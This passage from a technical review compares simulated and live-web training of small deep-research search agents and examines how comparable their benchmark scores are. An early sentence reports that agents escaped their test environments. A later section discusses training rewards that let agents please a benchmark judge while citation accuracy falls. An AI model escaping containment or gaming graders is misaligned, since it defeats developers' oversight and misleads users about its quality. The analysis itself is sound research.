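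Live search also makes rewards less reliable. Suppose two rollouts on the lighthouse question both try to open the coastal authority's register, and the page loads for only one of them. GRPO will then make one rollout more likely and the other less likely, although the agent made the same choice in both. Qu and colleagues cite AgentCPM-Explore, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on the live internet. Its developers reported that unstable web access was a major source of noise in the rewards, and reinforcement learning added only 3.8 points to its GAIA score.

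The largest AI companies also have a safety reason to avoid the live web. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents*, reports that OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its frontier models without internet access, after agents escaped from their test environments. For a small agent that can only send queries and read pages, cost and speed matter more.

### Stored and simulated webs

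A Wikipedia snapshot is the simplest substitute for the live web. Searches are free and fast, and the same query always returns the same passages. But Wikipedia is a single, fairly tidy website, so an agent that practises there rarely has to choose between a tourist site and an official register, or work out that a family-tree page is about the wrong person. A snapshot can also lack the evidence needed to answer the training questions. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the 2018 snapshot lacked it for about a third of the questions.

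A large crawl, such as the 15 million documents that OpenResearcher's teacher searched, has more of the variety of real web pages. Even a collection that large may not cover a particular question, so the developers added documents that support the answers.

Other projects invent the search results. In ZeroSearch, a language model imitates a search engine by writing the results. This needs no document collection, but Qu and colleagues object that it doesn't reproduce real pages faithfully. *SearchGym* (2026) trains agents in a synthetic web, and their performance rose steadily as they practised on more of its collection, with no sign of levelling off.

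LiteResearcher's environment is a local store of about 32 million real pages from more than a million websites. Qu and colleagues built the store and the training questions together:

1. A language model reads Wikipedia and BBC News articles and turns facts from them into questions with short answers.
2. The program deletes the article behind each question from the store, so the agent has to find the answer somewhere else.
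3. A language model checks each question against seven conditions. For example, the question must make sense on its own and have one specific, verifiable answer.
4. For each question that passes, the program searches the live web for related pages and adds them to the store.

Deleting the source could leave the store without the answer to a question. Before each stage of training, the agent therefore attempts every question eight times. The program then removes questions the agent never answers correctly, along with those that are too easy because it answers them correctly all eight times.

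To keep searches fast, the index represents each page by its title and a summary rather than by many passages. A search takes about 0.15 seconds, and opening a page takes about 0.17 seconds. According to Qu and colleagues, the usual commercial services take 1.5 to 2 seconds to search and 7.9 seconds to open a page.

During reinforcement learning, the agent made 45.8 million searches and opened pages 27.4 million times. Qu and colleagues estimate that commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for this, depending mainly on the search provider. They put their own cost at zero, but that counts only per-request fees, not the cost of the machines that ran the store or the live searches that filled it.

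Fast searches also let the developers collect new rollouts for every update. When they instead split each batch of rollouts across several updates, the reward rose sooner but later declined. The version with fresh rollouts reached 68.9% on GAIA, compared with 66.8% for the version with split batches. This is consistent with Wan and colleagues' view that stale rollouts hold search agents back.

### The evidence for a gap

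Wan and colleagues tested earlier 7-billion-parameter agents and two of their own on 1,176 questions from ten short-answer benchmarks, with four attempts per question. The table groups the agents by training environment.

| Agent | Practice environment | All questions | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | Language model imitating a search engine | 18.8 | 8.4 |
| R1-Searcher | Stored collection | 40.8 | 4.9 |
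| Search-R1 | Stored Wikipedia | 50.9 | 18.7 |
| DeepResearcher | Live web | 56.6 | 20.6 |
| ASearcher | Live web | 57.6 | 16.9 |
| Wan and colleagues' first agent | Live web | 61.4 | 26.2 |
| WebSailor | Live web | 66.8 | 34.0 |
| Wan and colleagues' best agent | Live web | 71.1 | 49.2 |

Every agent that trained on the live web has a higher overall score than every agent that didn't. Wan and colleagues conclude that live search during training substantially improves performance. The DR Tulu 2 team appears to cite their paper for earlier reports of a sim-to-real gap.

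This comparison can't isolate the effect of the search environment, because the agents come from different groups and differ in their training questions, rewards and amount of training. Wan and colleagues improved their own agent by 9.7 points while still using live search, through a better reward, a different algorithm, better questions and more tolerance of errors at test time. That gain is almost as large as the 10.5-point gap between Search-R1 and their first agent.

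The pattern is also less consistent on hard questions. Search-R1, which practised on Wikipedia, scored slightly higher on GAIA than ASearcher, which practised on the live web, and only two points below DeepResearcher. If practising on Wikipedia left an agent unable to handle the web, the weakness should have been clearest on a benchmark like GAIA.

By contrast, much of what LiteResearcher learned offline carried over to the live web. After fine-tuning on rollouts from Tongyi DeepResearch, it scored 55.6% on GAIA, and reinforcement learning in the local store raised this to 71.3% in tests that used live search and live pages. The practice questions also contributed. In a separate test, adding Qu and colleagues' synthetic questions to ordinary multi-hop questions raised the GAIA score from 58.7% to 66.8%.

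Qu and colleagues go further and write that local training matches or exceeds online training, citing LiteResearcher's win over AgentCPM-Explore on all eight benchmarks. Both agents have 4 billion parameters, but they come from different projects, so this comparison has the same weakness as Wan and colleagues', which had the opposite result. To measure the gap between local and online training, researchers have to train the same model twice and change only the search environment.

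### How DR-Anything builds an environment

The DR Tulu 2 team ran such a comparison with DR-Anything, a system that creates training questions and a matching search environment. The system starts with a collection of documents on a subject and a set of as few as 100 seeds, which can be names, facts or users' queries.

Suppose a developer has a collection of records from coastal authorities, and one of the seeds is the name of the lighthouse near Skarvik. DR-Anything would then work roughly as follows:

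1. A deep research agent starts from the seed and explores the collection. It might find the plans for the tower, a report on a storm that damaged it and the bill for the repairs.
2. From what it has found, this agent writes a research question and a verifier, which is the means of grading an answer. The agent in training will see only the question.
3. The system predicts which queries an agent would probably send while working on the question, such as "Skarvik lighthouse storm damage".
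4. It sends those queries to a real search engine once and adds the resulting web pages to the local collection.
5. During reinforcement learning, the agent searches and reads only this enlarged collection.

The fourth step makes the environment more like the web. The original records might contain only relevant and accurate documents, but the fetched pages could include the tourist site with the wrong height, a news story about a different storm and several useless pages. The agent can then practise telling good sources from bad ones.

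LiteResearcher had already fetched pages related to each question. Unlike LiteResearcher, DR-Anything chooses the pages by predicting an agent's searches, and it can start from any collection a developer supplies. Chen, Faria and colleagues used DR-Anything to build three environments, for general web search, company filings and scientific literature.

Local search also made longer training attempts practical. Ai2 reports that earlier open agents trained with context windows of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and in some cases with as few as 10 tool calls per attempt. DR Tulu 2 had a window of 128,000 tokens and a limit of 150 tool calls.

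### Simulated and live training compared

Chen, Faria and colleagues compared simulated training with live training across the three environments, then measured both agents' accuracy on the live web.

| | Untrained | Trained on the live web | Trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live-web accuracy (%) | 27.5 | 35.4 | 38.2 |
| Search fees for training | – | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Average wait for searches per rollout | – | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

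Simulated training raised accuracy by 10.7 points and live training by 7.9. Chen, Faria and colleagues report no sim-to-real gap, which is more cautious than saying simulation is better. The 2.8-point lead could be due to chance. With 1,000 test questions, for example, random variation in the answers alone would typically shift the difference by about 2 points, and repeating the training would produce a different agent.

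The team that measured the gap also designed the system, and DR Tulu 2 is too recent for another group to have repeated the test. The accuracy figures are averages over the same three domains that the environments cover, so they could obscure a gap in one domain, and they don't show how the two kinds of training would compare on an unfamiliar subject. DR Tulu 2's high average across ten benchmarks shows that simulated training can produce a strong agent, but live training might have done as well or better.

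The source of the questions may also have favoured simulation. DR-Anything writes each question from documents in its own collection, so the evidence is always available to an agent training there. A commercial search engine may not return the same company filing or scientific paper, which would leave an agent training on the live web with some questions it couldn't answer. Such questions harmed training in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

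The fees in the table cover only search. The $17.52 appears to be the cost of the one-time fetch, because searching the local collection costs nothing per query. The same amount would buy about 17,500 searches at $1 per thousand, the lower of the two prices that Qu and colleagues list. The $17.52 excludes the cost of the machines that store and search the documents, and of the language models that write the questions and predict the queries. The GPUs that train the agent cost extra with either kind of search.

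The difference in waiting time probably matters more than the difference in fees. A wait of 186 seconds over a rollout with 100 searches is a little under two seconds per search, about what Qu and colleagues report for commercial services. With faster search, adding GPUs continues to speed up training. Ai2 shows this in a chart of training updates per hour, but the live-web line is calculated from an assumed limit of 300 requests per second, so the advantage would differ for a developer with a different limit.

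*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) also compares local with live training, for an agent that works with images as well as text. Its developers trained one version on a local copy of Wikipedia and another with live Google results, using identical settings and a single pass through the training data. The live version scored 1.88 points higher on average across five benchmarks, but the local one trained 13.1 times faster. The developers attribute the small gap to their process reward, which they say teaches a way of searching that works with any search engine. But both versions used that reward, so the comparison can't show whether the reward kept the gap small.

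*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares training an agent in a simulated environment with training it on a live search engine. WideSearch, the test of broad information-gathering, measures how completely and accurately the agent finds the requested items. The agent scored 50.3% with simulated training and 45.6% with live training. Some of the final gap may come from one run lasting longer, because the simulated run was level or slightly ahead over the part of training that both runs covered.

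SearchGym's results include two versions of ASearcher, one trained locally and one trained on the web. The table lists them with the other comparisons. A positive number means the agent trained in simulation or locally did better.

| Comparison | Simulated or local environment | Test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Faria and colleagues | DR-Anything | Live-web accuracy in three domains | +2.8 |
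| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Simulated search results | WideSearch | +4.7 |
| *ProMMSearchAgent* | Copy of Wikipedia | Average of five benchmarks | −1.9 |
| ASearcher, in *SearchGym* | Local collection | GAIA | −12.6 |
| ASearcher, in *SearchGym* | Local collection | xbench-DeepSearch | +11.0 |

The two ASearcher results point in opposite directions. A question counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, and each benchmark has only about 100 questions, so chance could easily account for a difference of 7 points. SearchGym's own 7-billion-parameter agent beat the web-trained ASearcher by 17 points on xbench-DeepSearch and 3.9 on GAIA. The GAIA lead is four questions out of 103, and the two agents differ in other ways besides their search environment.

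Excluding ASearcher, the differences between simulated and live training are small, and two of the three favour simulation. Simulation compares much better here than in Wan and colleagues' table. The early offline agents may have done poorly more because of their questions, rewards and limited document collections than because they lacked live search.

### Realism and difficulty

An environment can prepare an agent for the live web without copying it exactly. Chen, Faria and colleagues kept the training questions the same and found that a document collection with fetched web pages gave better results than a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. They also varied the retriever, the program that picks documents for each query. Agents trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and were more accurate on the live web than agents trained with a stronger one that matches queries and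 documents by meaning.

They call the retriever result surprising, but it has a plausible explanation. If a strong retriever puts the right document at the top of the first search results, an agent can earn its reward without learning to reword a failed query. Real search engines often fail on hard questions, at least on the first attempt, and an agent trained with a weak retriever will have had more practice at handling those failures.

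*Qwen-AgentWorld* shows more clearly how an environment shapes an agent's habits. Its simulated search results are designed to leave out details, so the agent has to open pages to get them. Searches fell from about 5 to about 3.5 per rollout whether the agent trained in the simulation or on the live web. But page visits rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per rollout in the simulation. On the live web, they fell from 2.5 to 1.5 because the search results often contained enough information already.

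Which habit is better depends on the task. Opening a page can reveal that the 31 metres on the tourist site is the height of the lamp, not the tower. On an easier question, it may only waste time. Qu and colleagues report that a commercial page reader takes 7.9 seconds per page, so 2.5 extra visits add about 20 seconds to an answer. Developers who make a simulation harder than the web therefore risk training an agent to do unnecessary work.

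Extra difficulty also stops being useful when it makes a question impossible to answer. An agent can make up for a weak retriever by searching again, but it can't find a document that isn't in the collection. When OpenResearcher left out the supporting documents, the resulting student did worse than the untrained model.

DR-Anything could have a milder form of this problem. It fetches pages for predicted queries, but reinforcement learning may lead the agent to try others. If one of those would work on the live web but returns nothing useful from the local collection, training will discourage it. Developers could reduce this risk by collecting the agent's queries partway through training and fetching pages for those too. That would mean using the live web more than once, though still far less often than during live training.

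A stored collection also gets out of date. This doesn't matter for questions about the height of a tower, but many people use search agents to find out about recent events. LiteResearcher rejects questions with words such as "latest" or "currently" unless they specify a date, because the answers would change. Training on the remaining questions can teach the agent to find facts, but it gives the agent little practice in checking whether those facts are still true.

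## Can the published scores be compared with one another?

DR Tulu 2 scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, and Ai2 reports that it outperformed every other open deep research agent on nine of ten benchmarks. But Xie and colleagues report a higher BrowseComp score for QUEST-35B (64.6%), as do Du and colleagues for OpenSeeker-v2 (46.0%). All three scores can be accurate because the teams tested their agents under different conditions.

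### Three scores on one benchmark

QUEST-35B has two scores on the same 1,266 BrowseComp questions, 45.5% and 64.6%. For the higher one, Xie and colleagues used a strategy called discard-all. When the context window fills up, the program deletes everything the agent has found, and the agent starts again from the question. Discard-all added 19.1 points on BrowseComp and 8.5 on BrowseComp-Plus.

It seems surprising that discarding the history helps so much, because, as Xie and colleagues point out, it forces an agent to rediscover facts it has already verified. They condense the history during training and report the discard-all score to allow a fair comparison with proprietary agents. Discarding probably helps because each restart is a fresh attempt. BrowseComp answers are easy to check, so an agent that drops a wrong guess and tries again can recognise the right answer when it finds it.

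Some developers of large models test this way too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a BrowseComp score of 76.8% with discard-all for a model with 501 billion parameters. The test program also prompts the model for an answer when its turns are about to run out. An agent that never answers gets no credit, so this reminder gives the model a chance to score on some questions it would otherwise leave unanswered.

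If we use QUEST-35B's lower score, the three agents score 44.6%, 45.5% and 46.0%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so their order is uncertain. Their conditions also differ. OpenSeeker-v2 could make up to 200 tool calls and had a window of 256,000 tokens, with no condensing or clearing. DR Tulu 2 trained with up to 150 calls and half that window.

QUEST-35B's published score of 45.5% is still higher than DR Tulu 2's 44.6%. Chen, Faria and colleagues include QUEST-35B in their comparison, so its score there must have been lower than the published one. On BrowseComp-Plus, the one benchmark where DR Tulu 2 did not come first, it scored 53.1% against the leader's 53.6%, according to Le Fil IA. The published scores are higher, at 61.0% for QUEST-35B without discard-all and 54.8% for OpenResearcher, which is also in the comparison. QUEST-35B must therefore have scored at least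 7.4 points lower under Ai2's conditions than under its developers' own. OpenSeeker-v2 is missing from Ai2's chart of the ten-benchmark averages, so the claim that DR Tulu 2 is the best open agent may not cover it.

Testing every agent under the same conditions is fairer than copying published scores, but it can remove settings that an agent depends on. This may explain why Xie and colleagues could not reproduce Alibaba's published scores for Qwen3.5, even though they used the company's approach to managing context and its official format for tool calls. They suspect undisclosed differences in the prompts, the tools or the handling of websites that block bots.

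### Help from a larger model

Besides condensing QUEST's search history, GPT-5-mini summarizes each page QUEST opens. QUEST chooses the searches, but the proprietary model determines how much of each page and of the earlier history reaches it, so the 45.5% is a score for the two models together. Discard-all makes the condensing unnecessary, but the 64.6% presumably still depended on GPT-5-mini's page summaries.

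Helper models also complicate Ai2's comparison. DR Tulu 2 averaged 49.3 across the ten benchmarks, and its strongest rival, Tongyi DeepResearch with a page summariser, averaged 39.6. But Ai2's chart of accuracy against cost leaves out page summarisers for the open agents, so an agent designed to work with a helper may look cheaper and weaker there than it is in normal use.

Someone choosing a system to install needs the score of the whole system, including the helper, while someone studying what a small model can learn needs the score without outside help. QUEST would be a good model to test both ways. Its mid-training taught it to condense histories and extract information from pages, which are the two jobs GPT-5-mini does, so it could do them itself.

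### Copied scores

Du and colleagues copied all their baseline scores. Xie and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch and OpenResearcher themselves where published scores were missing. Shao and colleagues reused leaderboard results for many proprietary systems because new runs would have cost a few hundred dollars per benchmark.

As a result, the same system can have quite different scores in different papers.

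| System and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on BrowseComp | 54.9, Du and colleagues | 59.9, Xie and colleagues |
| GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam | 35.2, Xie and colleagues | 41.7, Du and colleagues |
| OpenAI o3 on Humanity's Last Exam | 20.2, Du and colleagues | 24.9, Xie and colleagues |
| Tongyi DeepResearch on DeepResearch Bench | 40.5, Xie and colleagues | 45.7, *O-Researcher* |
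| GPT-5 on DeepResearch Bench | 42.9, *O-Researcher* | 50.7, Shao and colleagues |

The differences probably come from reasoning settings, search tools and prompts. Even within *O-Researcher*, GPT-5 scores 46.8 on DeepResearch Bench in the main comparison and 42.9 in a test of different workflows.

Differences of this size can change a paper's conclusions. Shao and colleagues report that DR Tulu beat Tongyi DeepResearch on DeepResearch Bench by 45.4 to 40.6. The two agents would be level if Tongyi's score were replaced with the one the O-Researcher team reports.

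### Fixing the document collection

On the live web, an agent's score also depends on its search engine. BrowseComp-Plus removes this difference by giving every agent the same documents.

To build the collection, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported each clue. o3 found no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the researchers could not download pages needed for another 137. Student annotators checked the remaining 1,005 questions and accepted 830. GPT-4o then split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the researchers added pages from the Google results for these queries as distractions. The average question has about 6 supporting documents and 76 distracting ones.

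With the documents fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the retriever and measure its effect. They compared BM25, a standard method of keyword search, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches queries and documents by meaning. They also gave two models the supporting documents directly, so those models didn't have to search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Supporting documents provided |
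|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | – |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9 | 10.4 | – |

A better retriever raised every score and more than doubled those of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. It also changed the ranking, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than both with keyword search but lower than both with search by meaning. If two teams test their agents with different search engines, the ranking may therefore reflect the engines as much as the agents.

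The last column suggests that the weaker models struggle mainly with finding the evidence. GPT-4.1 led Qwen3-32B by 25 points when both searched by meaning, but by only 10 when they were given the documents. Qwen3-32B and Search-R1-32B made fewer than two searches per question, while GPT-5 made more than twenty.

Scores also depend on the tool agents use to read documents. In Chen and colleagues' main tests, agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each of five results. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

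Because a collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web, Chen and colleagues added general web pages until it held 9.8 million. They conclude that the larger collection did not change how the retrievers and agents ranked. But they tested only the two weakest agents on it, and the benefit of the better retriever shrank, from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B.

*CORE* (2026) includes a version of the benchmark with 553 million documents from a collection built for another purpose. In *T-Search* (2026), keyword search was the worst of the tested retrievers on BrowseComp-Plus but the best on two other benchmarks, so an agent that does well with one retriever on BrowseComp-Plus may need a different one on other benchmarks.

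Even two scores on BrowseComp-Plus may not be comparable. Chen and colleagues use all 830 questions and have GPT-4.1 judge the answers. *DAGent* (2026) uses 150 questions and relies mainly on GPT-4o-mini as the judge. *CAFE* requires an exact match with the stored answer.

Scores vary more by chance on small samples. Xie and colleagues used 130 questions from BrowseComp in their experiments on training stages and model sizes because full runs were too expensive. At a score of 45%, the standard error is 4.4 points on 130 questions, compared with 1.4 on the full set.

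### Comparing reports

Report scores are harder to compare because they also depend on whether an agent has learned to write reports. Shao and colleagues tested several short-answer agents on report tasks, giving them the benchmarks' official prompts and requiring full reports. ASearcher scored −13.0 on HealthBench, which deducts points for harmful responses, and Search-R1 scored −0.1. Both had been trained to give brief answers, so these scores are weak evidence of how well they search.

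An agent's score can depend heavily on its set-up. Shao and colleagues report that one version of WebThinker, an open 32-billion-parameter agent, averaged 28.9 across four report benchmarks when it worked like the other agents, and 50.2 when it used its developers' own fixed procedure for writing reports.

ScholarQA-CS2 creates a particularly large gap because half of its score depends on citations. The earlier open agents in the comparison don't write citations, so they get zero for that half. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 46.5, close to the maximum of 50 for a report without citations. DR Tulu scored 88.3. If citation precision and recall count equally, about 40.5 of those points came from citations and 47.8 from everything else, so the two agents were almost equal on the content of their reports.

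The zero for citations is reasonable, since a reader can't easily check a report that cites nothing, but it has a large effect on the average. DR Tulu leads Tongyi DeepResearch by an average of 15.6 points across all four benchmarks and 6.8 without ScholarQA-CS2.

DR Tulu's average lead over OpenAI's deep research, 65.6 to 64.9, also depends on that benchmark, because OpenAI's system is ahead on the other three. To save money, Shao and colleagues ran OpenAI's system on only 100 questions each from HealthBench and ResearchQA. If individual report scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, those two samples alone give OpenAI's average a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is more than DR Tulu's lead of 0.7.

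The choice of judge model adds further uncertainty. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, the judge they used in training, and the larger GPT-OSS-20B each rank three reports on each of 45 tasks. The two judges gave identical rankings on 28 tasks and agreed on 84% of all pairs of reports. Most disagreements involved reports with similar scores, so the judges are more reliable for large differences than for the gaps of a point or two that often separate agents on a leaderboard.

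Xie and colleagues also had four people rank reports on the 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks without knowing which system wrote them. OpenAI's system had the best average rank, 1.83, followed by Gemini's (2.09), QUEST (2.29) and Tongyi DeepResearch (3.79). The automatic scores also put QUEST ahead of Tongyi, but they put QUEST-35B slightly ahead of OpenAI's system too, by 48.2 to 47.0. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the human ranking used a newer version of OpenAI's system than the one that scored 47.0.

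### Rewards that resemble the test

QUEST and O-Researcher both used training rewards based on the four general qualities that DeepResearch Bench scores. An agent trained this way may learn to write reports that the benchmark's judge scores highly but that are no better in other respects.

*O-Researcher* provides some evidence of this risk. Training raised its 72-billion-parameter model from 33.4 to 48.5 on the benchmark's quality score, while the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 44.3% to 32.0%. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the quality score to 46.2 and lowered citation accuracy to 29.1%. Reinforcement learning then improved both slightly, so the reward can't be the main cause of either change. *O-Researcher* attributes the drop in accuracy to redundancy and noise in longer reports.

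Longer reports also contained more effective citations, with the average per report rising from 9 to 26. If effective citations are those that support their claims, the trained agent wrote roughly 81 citations per report, of which about 55 failed the check, while the base model wrote about 20, of which 11 failed.

QUEST-30B led Tongyi DeepResearch by a wider margin on LiveResearchBench than on DeepResearch Bench, which suggests that it learned more than how to score well on one benchmark. Comparing training runs that differed only in their reward criteria would give better evidence.

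### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Automatic citation checks can differ widely on which agents are reliable. *O-Researcher* reports results on two benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and DeepResearchGym. Both measure how often citations support the text, but they use different tasks and scoring methods.

| Agent | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearchGym |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 30.6% |
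| OpenAI's deep research (o3) | 78.0% | 33.5% |
| O-Researcher, 72 billion parameters | 32.0% | 51.5% |

O-Researcher ranks last on citations in one benchmark and first in the other. A citation score is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the benchmark, and comparing scores from different benchmarks can reverse the ranking.

Two judges using the same method agree much more closely. Xie and colleagues had two models check 500 pairs, each made up of a claim and a web page, and the models gave the same verdict on 91.8% of them. Most disagreements involved pages that wouldn't load or that supported only part of a claim. Agreement between two models doesn't prove that either is right, since both can make the same mistake.

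Citations in BrowseComp-Plus can be checked against human judgement, because annotators marked which documents support each answer. With semantic search, 91.8% of o3's citations pointed to one of those documents, as did 83.4% of GPT-5's and only 20.0% of Qwen3-32B's. GPT-5 cited sources in almost every answer, while o3 did so in 78%. The measure can undercount good citations, since an unmarked document could also contain useful evidence, but it can also overcount them because it doesn't check whether the document supports the particular sentence that cites it.

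### Leaked answers

Benchmark questions and answers can appear on the public web, where an agent may find the answer without doing the research. To guard against this, Du and colleagues filtered OpenSeeker-v2's search results to hide links related to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. That blocks one likely source, but copies may exist elsewhere. In BrowseComp-Plus, agents can't access the web.

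A fixed collection does not stop a base model from answering from memory if it saw the answers during its original training. The older models that Chen and colleagues tested showed little sign of this. With keyword search, Qwen3-32B found only 3.1% of the supporting documents and answered 3.5% of the questions correctly. If it had memorised many of the answers, it would have scored higher despite its poor searches.

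That result can't rule out leaks into newer base models such as Qwen3.5, which came out in February 2026, after both benchmarks. Developers could check by asking the base model the benchmark questions without search tools. Correct answers would need a closer look, because they could come from a leak, general knowledge or a lucky guess.

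## How small can the model be?

The best open deep research agent in Ai2's December 2026 tests has 4 billion parameters, while the runner-up, Tongyi DeepResearch, has 30.5 billion. The table lists open agents, including the 14-billion-parameter agent from *InfoAgent* (2025), roughly in order of size, with scores reported by their developers.

| Agent | Base model | Training | Date | Reported scores (%) |
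|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST-2B, 4B and 9B | Qwen3.5 models of the same sizes | Fine-tuning | Spring 2026 | 2B: about level with OpenAI's o3 on GAIA |
| LiteResearcher-4B | – | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Spring 2026 | GAIA 71.3 |
| DR-Tulu2-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Reinforcement learning | December 2026 | BrowseComp 44.6, GAIA 78.7 |
| DR Tulu-8B | Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | November 2025 | DeepResearch Bench 45.4 |
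| InfoAgent | Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | September 2025 | BrowseComp 15.3, xbench-DeepSearch 40.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Continued pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | October 2025 | BrowseComp 43.4, GAIA 70.9 |
| OpenSeeker-v2 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Fine-tuning | May 2026 | BrowseComp 46.0, xbench-DeepSearch 78.0 |
| QUEST-35B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Mid-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Spring 2026 | BrowseComp 45.5, GAIA 80.8 |

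Model size explains little of the difference in scores in this table. InfoAgent has more than three times as many parameters as DR-Tulu2-4B but about a third of its BrowseComp score. InfoAgent is also more than a year older and uses an older base model.

The parameter counts are also a poor guide to how much computation each agent does. Unlike the A3B models, DR-Tulu2-4B is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. It needs about an eighth of the memory of Tongyi DeepResearch but does slightly more computation per token.

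### One recipe at several sizes

QUEST comes closest to a clean test of size, which would train several models from one family in exactly the same way. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 2B, 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5 on the rollouts they had used for QUEST-35B, and tested them with the same tools and settings.

Larger models generally did better, but on most benchmarks the gap was surprisingly small. Xie and colleagues report that even the 2-billion-parameter model matched or beat systems such as OpenAI's o3 and deep research on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, where they give o3's scores as 70.5% and 24.9%. The 2B model was far behind on the two report benchmarks.

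QUEST's helper model, GPT-5-mini, may account for much of this pattern. With its help on a fact-finding task, the small model only has to choose searches and recognise the answer in a short extract. On a report task, the small model also has to organise material from many pages and write a long text without GPT-5-mini's help. Without the helper, the 2B model might fall behind on fact-finding too.

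The smaller models were also trained without the reinforcement learning that improved QUEST-35B's reports, so a 2B model with the full training might write better reports than QUEST-2B.

The samples were also small, with 103 questions from GAIA and 130 from each of three other benchmarks. Samples this small would reveal a collapse in performance, but could easily miss a five-point drop between one model size and the next.

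On easier questions, Coelho and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model led their 1.7-billion-parameter one by 8.9 points after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning with recycled questions, the lead was 5.3 points. The smaller model gained more from reinforcement learning, though it also had more room to improve.

### Looking facts up instead of remembering them

Large models know more because they have more parameters to store facts in, but a model that can search needs to remember fewer of them. Chen, Faria and colleagues ran DR Tulu 2 and its base model with and without search to test how much of the agent's improvement depends on searching. The table shows averages over nine of the ten benchmarks. The one left out appears to be BrowseComp-Plus, judging by the ten-benchmark averages.

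| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 6.9 | 31.4 |
| DR-Tulu2-4B | 7.9 | 48.8 |

Giving the untrained model search raised its score by 24.5 points. Training added 17.4 points with search but only 1.0 without it. The model evidently learned very few new facts in training, and nearly all of its improvement came from getting better at finding and using information.

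The test doesn't separate finding documents from using them, but the BrowseComp-Plus results suggest that finding them is harder for weaker models. If a fairly weak model can use the right documents once it has them, a small model can improve a great deal by learning to search well, without storing more facts.

This improvement is easier to judge alongside the complete results. Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that tracks open-weight models, reproduces the averages over ten benchmarks from the agent's model card in *DR-Tulu2-4B* (2026).

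| Model | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 30.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, with a page summariser | 39.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40.8 |
| DR-Tulu2-4B | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 50.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 67.9 |

"Untrained" here means without Ai2's training for deep research. On these benchmarks, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averages 19.4 points higher than the untrained 4-billion-parameter one. Training the small model raised its average by 18.5 points, making up for almost all of a hundredfold difference in size. DR-Tulu2-4B also beat Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token, by 8.5 points.

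Model size may still matter. The 397-billion-parameter model would probably improve too with the same training, and it might then be well ahead of the trained small model. The comparison is most useful to someone choosing between running a very large general model and training a small one for this job.

The developers' own test scores are also consistent with larger models having some advantage. Xie and colleagues and Ai2 both report results on the same four benchmarks, and QUEST-35B has the higher score on each.

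| Benchmark | DR-Tulu2-4B | QUEST-35B |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 44.6 | 45.5 |
| GAIA | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 53.1 | 61.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 31.7 | 37.2 |

The first two differences are small enough to be chance. On BrowseComp-Plus, DR-Tulu2-4B was at a disadvantage because it used keyword search. The difference on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to dismiss. Its questions require expert reasoning as well as facts, and a search engine can't supply the reasoning. A larger model could plausibly keep an advantage there, although QUEST-35B also had GPT-5-mini's help.

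The ranking reverses in the tests by Chen, Faria and colleagues, because no earlier open agent averaged more than 39.6 in them. Those earlier agents include LiteResearcher-4B and ABSeeker-4B, an agent from August 2026 that trained with live web search. Both are about the same size as DR-Tulu2-4B but scored at least 9.7 points lower. The choice of base model and training clearly makes a large difference among agents with 4 billion parameters.

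### Smaller models or newer ones?

Small agents improved quickly between 2025 and 2026, but so did their base models. Xie and colleagues used the same recipe for the two larger QUEST models, so comparing them gives an estimate of how much a newer base model adds.

| Benchmark | QUEST-30B (Qwen3) | QUEST-35B (Qwen3.5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 37.0 | 45.5 | +8.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 48.2 | 61.0 | +12.8 |
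| Mind2Web 2 | 28.6 | 30.7 | +2.1 |
| WideSearch | 54.2 | 60.6 | +6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24.6 | 37.2 | +12.6 |
| GAIA | 69.0 | 80.8 | +11.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 45.3 | 48.2 | +2.9 |
| LiveResearchBench | 74.1 | 68.2 | −5.9 |

The newer base model raised the average by 6.4 points. The extra 5 billion parameters may have contributed a little, but QUEST's results across sizes suggest that an increase this small has little effect. Scores improved most on tasks with short answers. They rose slightly on one report benchmark and fell by more on the other.

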